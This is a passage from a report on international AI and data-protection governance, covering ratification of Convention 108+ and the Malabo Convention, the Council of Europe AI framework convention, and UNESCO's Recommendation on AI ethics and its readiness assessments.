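Twelve states have signed without ratifying: Belgium, Cabo Verde, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Sweden, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. Ten of them signed on the first day, including Sweden, which passed the world's first national privacy law.

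Seven of the twelve are EU members that already apply the GDPR, so opposition to privacy law is very unlikely to be the reason. Any four of those seven could bring the protocol into force. The EU authorised its members to ratify in 2019, but they have little to gain at home, because the GDPR already gives their citizens similar or stronger rights and their companies free data flows within Europe. A busy parliament can easily postpone a bill that changes almost nothing in domestic law. Norway has even less reason to ratify quickly, as it has applied the protocol provisionally since February 2019.

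National security may be a further obstacle. The GDPR does not cover it, whereas Convention 108+ does and allows exceptions only under conditions, including independent review. France ratified Convention 108+ with a declaration that its military and intelligence services would not have to report data breaches to the regulator. Other governments may be wary for the same reason, though this is a guess.

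States outside the EU face more work because their laws must meet the new standard by the time they ratify. Moldova, for example, signed in February 2023 and passed a new privacy law in 2024 before completing ratification. Russia signed on the first day, but the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and treats its signature as suspended. Because Russia remained a party to the original convention, entry into force by agreement of every party became practically impossible.

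The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, recognised the risk of slow ratification in 2017, while governments were still negotiating the protocol. It recommended a procedure for checking progress on ratification and, if the protocol had no prospect of taking effect soon, the adoption of a new convention. A new convention could have taken effect among a few willing states, as the original did with five. The negotiators amended the original instead, which kept all the parties under a single text but let the slowest to ratify delay the changes for the rest.

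### The Malabo Convention

The African Union (AU) adopted its own treaty, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 15 of the AU's 55 member states. Mauritania became the fifteenth on 9 May 2023 (Data Protection Africa, 2023), and the treaty took effect that June, almost nine years after its adoption. Convention 108+ will have taken longer if it has not entered into force by the autumn of 2027, though a much larger share of its possible members has already ratified it.

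When the treaty took effect, many of the countries that matter most to an African data market had not ratified it, including Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia (EU Cyber Direct, *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*). Benin and Chad signed in 2015 but still had not ratified by July 2024 (African Union, 2024).

Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025), which counted 16 ratifications of the Malabo Convention, attributes the delay to the treaty's structure. The treaty combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, which African countries have usually put in separate laws, and those countries also define cybercrime differently. A government that likes the privacy chapter must accept the whole treaty and persuade several ministries to agree to it. This explanation is good, but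 the lack of a reward probably mattered too. Ratifying Malabo opens no foreign market, whereas five African states have joined Convention 108, to which the EU gives some weight.

Morocco, South Africa, Kenya and Egypt have not joined the Malabo Convention, but all four had privacy laws before it took effect. Nigeria, also outside the treaty, passed its own in the same month. National legislation therefore spread across much of the continent without the treaty. These countries still lack a common standard that would let data move between them, and anyone bringing a cross-border complaint has to deal with a different statute in each country.

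Interest in the treaty has grown since it took effect. Kenya's cabinet approved joining in September 2025. *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance* (Otieno, 2025) predicts that this will change how the country manages data and prosecutes cybercrime. In October the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights urged other governments to ratify (allAfrica's *Gambia*). The Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), a campaign group, now counts 20 ratifications, four more than Chatham House counted in October 2025. Even 20 would be only just over a third of the AU's members.

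## The Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights

In September 2024, 43 years after Convention 108, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. It is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it protects the rights of people. The negotiators made the text flexible to attract members from well beyond Europe. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, so it did not yet bind anyone.

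### The negotiations

In 2019, the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI and human rights was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and wrote the text. All 46 member states took part. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), so did the EU, the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. No African country took part, and neither did China, India or Brazil.

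Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry attended as observers. Early in 2023, reportedly at the request of the United States, the governments moved the drafting into a group that observers could not attend. NGOs could still comment on drafts, but they had much less access than the campaigners for the International Criminal Court, who had followed every working group in Rome.

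The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU was finishing its AI Act, which regulates companies directly, and wanted the treaty to cover them too. The United States wanted the treaty to bind governments and let each country decide whether to cover companies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova interprets the treaty's treatment of public authorities and companies in the context of its negotiation. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopted the compromise text on 17 May 2024.

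### What a government promises

The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people.

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires each party to make sure that AI, from design to retirement, is consistent with that party's human rights obligations. Parties must also try to stop people from using AI to undermine elections, courts and public debate. The convention's principles, which cover dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability, are very general. On reliability, for example, a government must take measures "as appropriate".

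The convention's most specific duties concern people affected by AI systems. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide which claimants to investigate, and one of them loses a benefit. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that the office documents how the system works and how the office uses it. The claimant must be able to get enough of this information to contest the decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Governments must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human.

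Governments must repeatedly assess the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, require tests before first use. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they find incompatible with human rights. The convention itself bans no uses of AI, so two parties could reach opposite conclusions about face recognition in public squares, for example, and both still comply.

Almost every duty in the convention is to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can comply using laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, these measures can include non-binding guidance, and the convention is not meant to create new human rights. A country with good laws on privacy and discrimination might therefore change very little.

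Each party to the convention must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The conference consists of government representatives, unlike the committees of independent experts that monitor the UN human rights treaties. It can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. A party can leave a little over three months after giving notice, compared with a year for members of the International Criminal Court.

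### Four choices that made joining easier

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a city's fraud-detection software. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a government only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The government must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures under the second option, so a government could encourage companies to sign a code of conduct and claim to have complied. It can change its declaration at any time.

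A government can also choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when an agency uses them for civilian purposes. It does not cover national defence, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use.

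The convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal countries. A federal country's central government must comply, but the country can reserve the right not to impose duties on its states or provinces in matters that its constitution leaves to them. The explanatory report says the aim was to let as many countries as possible join.

The non-European states that helped negotiate the treaty can sign and ratify it just as Council of Europe members can. Countries that did not take part must wait until the treaty is in force, and the Committee of Ministers can then invite them to join only if every existing party agrees. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea did not take part, so they cannot sign the treaty today.

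### Three declarations on private companies

Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had filed declarations on private companies by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The other 18 signatories do not have to file theirs until they ratify.

| | Norway | Ukraine | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
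| Date | 5 September 2024, on signing | 15 May 2025, on signing | 15 May 2026, on ratifying |
| Choice | Applies the convention's principles and obligations to companies | Takes "other appropriate measures" | Applies the principles and obligations to companies by implementing the AI Act |
| What remains open | How Norwegian law will do this | Which measures it will take | How far other EU law fills any gaps |

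The difference would matter to someone denied a loan by a private bank based on an AI system's recommendation. If the system could significantly affect human rights, Norway would have to make sure that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision. An applicant in France would rely on existing rights under the AI Act and other EU law. Ukraine would have to address the risk in some way, but it could start with a voluntary code for banks.

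Norway makes the strongest promise because it accepts the convention's own standard. The EU accepts the same standard but ties it to a statute that it can amend. If the EU later loosened the AI Act, other parties could object that the Act no longer met the convention's principles, but only at a conference of governments. Ukraine's declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3, so it gives other parties almost nothing to check. Ukraine also excluded Russian-occupied territory, where it cannot enforce any law.

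### Why states choose framework conventions

A framework convention starts with broad duties and a standing forum, and leaves the detail to later treaties called protocols. In the best-known success, states met in Vienna in 1985 and promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, without specifying them. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited the production of specific gases. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* contrasts this method with the piecemeal one, in which states negotiate a separate treaty for each problem and set up no process for further agreements.

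The two legal scholars see good reasons to prefer a framework convention for AI. Governments that distrust each other can agree on aims long before they agree on rules, and a vague text is less controversial to join. Joining also secures a place in later negotiations. Powerful states can choose new partners for every issue under the piecemeal method, but members of a framework convention know that the others will have to deal with them again.

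However, the detail may never be added, and Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They therefore recommend a hybrid, with exact rules on issues where states already agree and broad duties on the rest. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating shipments in detail and leaving a later protocol to set out who pays for damage.

Villalobos and Maas do not think the Council of Europe's convention can serve as the new global treaty they have in mind. It has the usual parts of a framework convention, namely a statement of purpose, broad commitments and a conference that can consider additions. But it sets neither a subject nor a date for a first protocol, and it has few of the exact rules that a hybrid treaty would need. The Council of Europe has also used "framework" more loosely. In its 1995 framework convention on national minorities,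 the word means that governments choose how to pursue broad goals. That convention has never had a protocol, and the AI convention could easily end up without one too.

An amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The same rule has delayed the modernised Convention 108. The drafters expected major changes to come through separate protocols instead, which could avoid such delays if willing states can go ahead without the rest.

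### Whether the concessions hollowed out the treaty

Critics objected to the concessions before states had signed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which was part of the EU's delegation, warned in March 2024 that countries would apply the draft very differently because it was so general. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also considered the objections. Its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir, presented a committee report proposing improvements to the draft, but the assembly could only give an opinion.

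Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported similar complaints when the treaty opened for signature. Lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird said that governments only have to report their actions, with no strict criteria for enforcement. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argued that the treaty is not especially binding because states have a choice in how they apply it to companies, and that the security exemption would exclude Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Villalobos and Maas add that most of the obligations repeat states' existing ones, and that the text does not adequately address the risks of the most advanced models.

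Defenders of the treaty can point first to its wording, which requires a government to address risks from private companies, whichever option it declares, and bars it from using the convention to reduce its existing human rights obligations. According to the explanatory report, the drafters expect governments that choose the weaker option to change their approach as they regulate companies more. Europeans can also still take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, which has binding powers that the convention's conference lacks. People in Canada, Japan and the United States have no access to that court.

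The critics are only partly right about security. Military targeting falls under the exclusion of national defence, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 gives it no authority over defence. A stricter national security clause would not have changed that. The clause still leaves a gap, because a government decides first which surveillance counts as national security, and there may be no outside body to correct it.

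The objection about companies is much harder to answer. Article 3(1)(b) lets a government choose not to apply most of the convention's detailed duties to the private sector, where much of AI development takes place. This has some of the same effect as a reservation, even though the convention's ban on reservations looks strict compared with the children's convention, to which some governments attached exceptions of unlimited breadth.

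The best argument for the concession is that a strict treaty with only European members would have added little, because the AI Act already binds companies in 27 of those countries. The convention was supposed to add value by including countries such as the United States and Japan. Supporters of a strong criminal court outvoted the United States in Rome in 1998, but the governments in Strasbourg accommodated it, and it signed the convention on the first day. Whether the concession was worth making depends on ratification, since the weaker text will remain even if the United States never joins. Two years later, none of the non-European signatories had ratified.

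### Signatures and the rule on entry into force

Ten signatories joined on the first day, 5 September 2024: Andorra, the EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eunews reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, hoped ratifications would follow quickly. New signatures have since become rare.

| Year | New signatories | Total |
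|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The first ten, then Montenegro | 11 |
| 2025 | Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| 2026, to October | Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | 21 |

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A Council of Europe leaflet says the signatories include "all G7 members", which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, none of which has signed.

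Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If the last ratification needed came on 10 January 2027, for example, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. The treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Of the 21 signatories, 15 are member states. Even if all four ratifications had come in October 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

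Some websites nevertheless report that the treaty is already in force. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrote that enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect that November, and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among them. As of October 2026, the United Kingdom and Norway had not ratified it, and France had not signed it.

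The delay is not unusual so far. Convention 108 also needed five ratifications and took almost five years from signature to entry into force. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold as the AI convention, took over two and a half years. But until the treaty is in force, no country from outside the original negotiations can join.

The cybercrime convention also shows that countries can stay out of a treaty for years after they become free to join. Villalobos and Maas note that Brazil did not join until 2022 and that India still had not, partly because neither had helped to write it. They expect some countries to avoid the AI convention for the same reason.

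### How the EU ratified

The European Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. Its plan, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces in part, was to implement the convention only through EU law, chiefly the AI Act. Ratification would therefore require no new legislation.

The European Parliament had to consent to the convention because it covers areas where Parliament shares the power to make law. In such votes Parliament can accept or reject a treaty but not amend it. It accepted the convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, the two members who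 led Parliament's work on the convention, presented it as a way for the EU to lead with democratic and human-centred values. The headline is slightly wrong, since the EU had signed 18 months earlier and this vote cleared the way for ratification.

The member states' governments gave their approval on 21 April. The legal basis for their decision is the EU's power to regulate its internal market, according to the Polish text (Council of the European Union, *Decyzja Rady (UE) 2026/1080*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

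None of the 27 EU member states has signed the convention individually. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, and the Commission believes the convention qualifies because it overlaps so much with the AI Act. This keeps the EU's position uniform but makes it harder for the convention to enter into force. All 27 countries belong to the Council of Europe, and any three of them could have supplied the three ratifications required from Council members.

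Support among Council of Europe states is broader than it first appears from the list of signatories. Of the 19 that are not EU members, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed. Five of the eleven non-European states that took part in the negotiations have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The negotiators made much of the text flexible for the sake of these non-European participants, but European states have signed at a much higher rate.

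### Where ratification stands in six countries

The United Kingdom, Norway, the United States, Canada, Japan and Switzerland had signed the convention but not ratified it by October 2026. Each has its own ratification procedure to complete.

| Country | Signed | What ratification involves |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block it |
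| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Parliament must consent if the treaty is especially important or requires new law |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | Two thirds of the Senate must agree, unless the president treats the convention as an executive agreement |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | The government normally presents the treaty to the House of Commons for 21 sitting days and passes any necessary law first |
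| Japan | 11 February 2025 | The Diet, Japan's parliament, must approve a treaty that requires new law or spending |
| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | Parliament must approve the treaty and any changes to Swiss law, and voters may be able to force a referendum |

Switzerland has the clearest plan for ratifying the convention. Its government announced in February 2025 that it would do so, and ordered a draft of the necessary legal changes for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament still has to debate the changes, so ratification before 2028 would be quick for Switzerland.

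Norway has already chosen the most demanding option for companies, and it expects to adopt the EU's AI Act through the European Economic Area, which extends much EU law to three non-members. It therefore has little reason to fear the convention's obligations, though it may prefer to finish its domestic AI law first. British ministers welcomed the treaty when they signed it. Computer Weekly reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would strengthen the country's approach "once in force". British companies do not yet know which option their government will choose for them.

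Canada signed a month after its proposed AI law had lapsed in Parliament, and Japan's AI law of May 2025 relies on cooperation with companies and imposes no fines for violations. Both countries would find it easier to promise "other appropriate measures" than to apply the convention directly to companies. Whether they ratify may depend on Article 3(1)(b), which allows either approach.

The United States is the least likely of the six to ratify soon. Joe Biden's administration signed the convention two months before the election that returned Donald Trump to power, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. A year later, his administration announced that the country would leave the Council of Europe's Venice Commission. The United States is still listed as a signatory, but a president does not have to send the convention to the Senate.

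### HUDERIA and the missing reward

The Council of Europe encourages ratification mainly by making the treaty easier to carry out. Its most developed tool is HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that negotiated the convention adopted it in November 2024, drawing on work by the Alan Turing Institute in London. It is guidance that governments and companies can use whether or not their country has joined the treaty, and it has four main parts:

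1. An agency looks at what the system is for, how its developers built it and where people will use it. This shows whether the system poses enough risk to need a full assessment, or so much that the agency should abandon it.
2. It identifies the people whom the system could affect and consults them, paying particular attention to groups that are easy to overlook.
3. It estimates how serious each possible harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it.
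4. It plans how to avoid or reduce the harms, and how to compensate people for those that remain. It then repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

If a welfare office followed these steps before buying fraud-detection software, it might discover that the system flags people with irregular earnings far more often than others. It could then change the system before anyone lost a benefit. The method turns the convention's general duty to manage risk into practical steps. A ministry with few specialists can adopt it without designing its own, but the method cannot make an unwilling agency act on the findings.

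The convention also encourages its parties to help other states meet its standards and join, though the explanatory report says this help need not include money. The Council of Europe holds conferences too, and its *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes one in Zurich on 7 September 2026 as a chance to take stock of support and advance practical work. Such meetings help officials who already want to ratify, but give a finance minister or a busy parliament little reason to hurry.

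Ratifying the convention does not give a country easier access to any market. Convention 108 makes data transfers between its members easier, but nothing comparable exists for AI. A Uruguayan company that wants to sell hiring software in France must comply with the AI Act whether or not Uruguay ratifies. Countries outside the Council of Europe that join must also pay a small contribution towards the cost of the conference.

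The prospect of EU membership may encourage some states to sign the convention. Seven of the 15 member states that have signed are candidates to join the EU: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Another three, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, belong to the European Economic Area. These ten countries either expect to adopt the EU's AI rules or will have to if they join, so the convention adds little to their burden, and signing it shows goodwill towards the EU. This incentive may not extend to ratification, because a signature already shows that goodwill and the EU does not require candidates to ratify.

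The threshold is low enough that a few small states could still bring the treaty into force. Ratifications by Andorra, Moldova, Montenegro and San Marino would be enough alongside the EU's. Other countries could then apply to join, but the treaty would bind very few companies that the AI Act does not already cover.

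## UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, adopted without ratification

The UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) produced its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in only two years, and 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. They included China, India, Brazil and the countries of Africa, none of which took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations. The Recommendation is soft law, so no government had to ratify it. Most of it concerns the rights of people, but it also advises governments against making AI systems legal persons.

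### From mandate to adoption

UNESCO's General Conference, where every member state has a vote, commissioned the recommendation in November 2019. Twenty-four independent experts wrote a draft in spring 2020 and revised it after a worldwide consultation. Government delegates then negotiated online in April and June 2021. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 member states took part, so about 90 of the states that later adopted the text did not. Delegates got through very little of the draft in the first week, so experts from 70 countries spent more than forty further hours on over 300 amendments.

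UNESCO's constitution requires a simple majority to adopt a recommendation and a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention. According to a UNESCO brochure, the General Conference adopted the recommendation on AI ethics by acclamation, so no state had to declare its position in a vote.

UNESCO's constitution gives governments two duties even when a text is only a recommendation. Each must submit the text to its competent authorities, such as its parliament or the responsible ministries, within a year, and must later report on what it has done. It does not have to follow the advice. Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement such texts, but members softened even that obligation for AI by agreeing to Russia's request to add that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". *The Annual AI Governance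 Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, therefore overstates the case when it says the text "commits all 194 Member States" to its principles.

The recommendation's lack of legal force helped supporters of strong wording. When Russia and Iran tried to tie a paragraph on open data to domestic law, a large majority refused, partly because the text was not binding. The two countries also failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights. But the delegates dropped wording that described access to information and being told about algorithmic processing as rights.

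### The human rights provisions

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers AI systems from research to disposal and gives guidance to companies as well as governments. Under the Recommendation, a welfare office that uses AI to decide whose benefits to stop should tell claimants that AI informed the decision, give them the reasons, and let them put their case to a member of staff who can correct a mistake. People should have a remedy against discrimination by algorithms and, with some exceptions, be able to see and erase their personal data in AI systems. If a public authority finds that a system would violate human rights, the state should prohibit its use.

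Some of the recommendation's provisions go further than the Council of Europe convention, which bans no uses of AI. Under the recommendation, governments and companies should not use AI "for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to it. The text defines neither term in the quoted passage, so China, whose police run one of the world's largest camera networks, could adopt that provision and deny that it applied to Chinese policing.

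### The clause on legal personality

Under paragraph 68, governments that write rules on AI should take into account that responsibility for the harm AI systems do must always lie with humans or with legal persons such as companies, and that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves".

The Recommendation's statement on the status of AI systems has the support of more governments than any other. The Council of Europe convention has no such clause, and earlier positions were regional or national. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", then took the opposite view in 2020. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017, largely as publicity, that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. In 2021 it adopted the Recommendation along with UNESCO's other member states.

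Agreement on the half-sentence in paragraph 68 was weaker than the recommendation's adoption by 193 states suggests. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded a "strong consensus" for keeping the clause, but Japan commented that it was important to leave the question open, because there was no international consensus and it might matter later. Japan did not block the text. States adopted the document as a whole, and some may have paid little attention to this clause.

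The delegates cited the principle of human oversight to justify the clause. If an AI system were a legal person, its maker might blame the system for an accident and leave the victim to sue a piece of software with no money. That is a good argument against giving AI systems the kind of personhood that companies have. It does not address the other argument for personhood, that some future system might be able to suffer, but the clause rules out legal personality on that ground too. The closest the Recommendation comes to discussing suffering in AI is its advice to make the public aware that people tend to treat AI as human.

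The clause is also unclear about a company run by AI software without human managers, since the legal person is the company rather than the software. Another paragraph assigns responsibility to people or "existing legal entities", which suggests that governments should not create a new kind of entity to bear it.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO spreads the Recommendation mainly by helping governments apply it. Its most widely used tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in Prague in December 2022. Governments volunteer to be assessed, and the *Readiness assessment methodology* sets out how they and UNESCO divide the work. The assessors examine five aspects of the country. The findings below come from UNESCO (2025).

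| Aspect | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| Legal | Chile's ministries coordinated poorly on the quality and sharing of data |
| Social and cultural | Women made up fewer than 30 per cent of science and engineering students in Senegal |
| Scientific and educational | Only 15 per cent of South Africans had basic computing skills, against about 44 per cent worldwide |
| Economic | Indonesia spent 0.2 per cent of its national income on research and development |
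| Technical | Internet access in Kenya was 17 per cent in rural areas and 44 per cent in towns |

The assessors also consult widely. In India they heard from more than 600 participants from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). The law firm Ikigai Law worked on the report with UNESCO and the government's IndiaAI Mission. The report recommends policies, which the government can ignore, and UNESCO uses it to decide what help to offer.

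Many of these indicators measure a country's capacity to develop and use AI rather than its respect for rights. A state with fast internet, well-funded laboratories and a skilled workforce could score well on them and still use AI to track dissidents.

In 2025, UNESCO counted "over 70" countries with AI readiness assessments finished or under way. More have started since, including Kazakhstan, which began in May 2026 according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*.

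Outside donors have made this growth possible. Japan has paid for assessments in 24 countries, despite its doubts about paragraph 68. The European Commission is supporting 18 and the Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, 15. A government therefore gets a free study of its weaknesses and perhaps more help afterwards. In Georgia, the EU funded the work and can use the findings to tailor its support to the gaps, according to *Advancing Ethical AI Readiness in Georgia* (2026), published by the consultancy PMCG. Such help is a mild material inducement, since the country does not have to pass any test to benefit.

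### What followed in Chile and elsewhere

Chile was among the first countries to finish an assessment. It found that ministries coordinated poorly, and that Chile had no policy on AI and the environment and knew little about how AI affected children, women and sexual minorities. In May 2024 the government published a revised national AI policy that drew on these findings, and it also sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk. The bill was still before Congress at the end of 2025.

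UNESCO can take some credit for the revised policy. Its influence on the bill is harder to establish, because the bill's risk categories closely resemble those of the EU's AI Act. Chile also filled another gap by passing a new data protection law in 2024, but Congress had been debating it since 2017, more than two years before UNESCO decided to write a recommendation.

In India and Kazakhstan, the rules came first. India's technology ministry issued guidelines on governing AI in November 2025, three months before the assessment report came out. Kazakhstan's president signed a law on AI the same month, half a year before the country's assessment started. Both assessments could still influence later revisions, but they cannot explain the original rules. Cambodia was still drafting a data protection law and guidelines on AI ethics and had no final AI strategy, according to the *Cambodia AI Readiness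 Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

### Impact assessments, forums and reports

An ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system, while a readiness assessment examines a country. Before a police force buys software to predict burglaries, for example, it should work out whom the software might harm, let outsiders review it and, where appropriate, publish the results. The impact assessment resembles the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method but also covers the environment and labour rights. Russia wanted both assessments available only on request. Other states replied that the text already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". A network of specialists advises governments on using both tools, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

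UNESCO also brings officials together at global forums, which it has held in Prague, Kranj in Slovenia, and Bangkok. At the Bangkok forum in 2025, participants reviewed one another's readiness assessments. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Santiago in October 2023 and agreed to cooperate on AI ethics. Each country's national commission for UNESCO can follow up at home. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a workshop for officials and companies in Rwanda, and work in Bahrain on guidelines for teachers and students. If persuasion or acculturation is spreading the Recommendation, it probably happens at the global and regional meetings, where a minister can see that neighbouring countries have already published a report.

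Periodic reporting is the only follow-up that members cannot formally decline. UNESCO usually asks for reports on a recommendation every four years. An evaluation of how UNESCO monitors its cultural treaties and recommendations (UNESCO, 2024) confirms that all members must report on the recommendations, although these are not binding. In the reports on AI, governments describe their own conduct. The UN human rights treaties set up expert committees to question governments, but the Recommendation does not. It also gives individuals no way to complain.

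### The OECD Principles and the General Assembly resolution

Two other non-binding texts cover similar ground. The OECD adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019, and 47 governments, counting the EU, now adhere to them. They are much shorter than UNESCO's text and call for AI that respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. A month later, the G20 group of large economies drew its own AI principles from them, which brought in China, India and Russia. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) names the OECD text as one that the Council of Europe convention builds on. The second text is a UN General Assembly resolution, which the United States proposed and more than 120 states co-sponsored. The Assembly, whose membership is as wide as UNESCO's, adopted it without a vote in March 2024. The resolution calls on states to stop using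 AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it excludes military AI and has no equivalent of UNESCO's readiness assessment. Neither the OECD principles nor the resolution takes a position on legal personality for AI systems.

### Whether soft law changes anything

Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. UNESCO and the Council of Europe both began work in 2019. UNESCO's text has been available to every ministry since 2021, while the Council of Europe's convention still binds nobody. The recommendation includes a position on mass surveillance that many governments would probably have refused to accept in a treaty. Soft law can also supply wording for binding law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use versions of the OECD's non-binding definition of an AI system.

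The case against soft law is that governments accept it readily because it requires nothing of them. The evidence from national policies is fairly discouraging for UNESCO. Chile revised a policy after its assessment, but India and Kazakhstan wrote their rules before they were assessed, and it is hard to find a statute that a country passed only because of the Recommendation. Governments that volunteer for an assessment were also likely to be planning to act already, a problem that also affects studies of treaty ratification. UNESCO's 2025 account lists activities and findings without comparing these countries with similar ones that did not take part.

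The Recommendation has probably changed what officials study and discuss, especially in countries with few AI specialists. There is much less reason to think it has changed how governments treat people. General compliance with paragraph 68, which opposes legal personhood for AI systems, is weak evidence of the paragraph's influence, because hardly any government wanted to grant such personhood. Its influence would be visible only if a government wanted to grant it and held back.

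### The American withdrawal

The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and it followed the negotiations as an observer. It had left in 1984 and again after a 2017 decision, and it returned in 2023, according to WACC's *US exit from UNESCO underscores need for civil society to step up*. In July 2025 it announced a third withdrawal. Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reports that this takes effect on 31 December 2026 and that it remains a full member until then. The decision still stood in late September 2026, when the Chinese news site 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026) listed UNESCO among the bodies the United States has said it will leave.

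The financial damage from the US exit should be limited. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* estimates that the US contributes 8 per cent of the annual budget, and IGCC's *Here We Go Again* notes that UNESCO had openly tried to protect itself from "America risk". The readiness assessments depend heavily on funding from Japan, the EU and a private foundation, so they are less exposed than programmes that rely on members' regular contributions. WACC, a charity that works on communication rights, still expects some programmes to slow down unless other donors provide funding.

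The US withdrawal does not change the Recommendation's legal status, since there was no ratification to revoke. But the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, will no longer have to report on how it has applied the Recommendation, and experts told Axios that China will gain influence in the UN system. Even so, several US states have passed their own laws denying AI systems legal personhood, in line with paragraph 68.

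## Model laws and copied laws on AI

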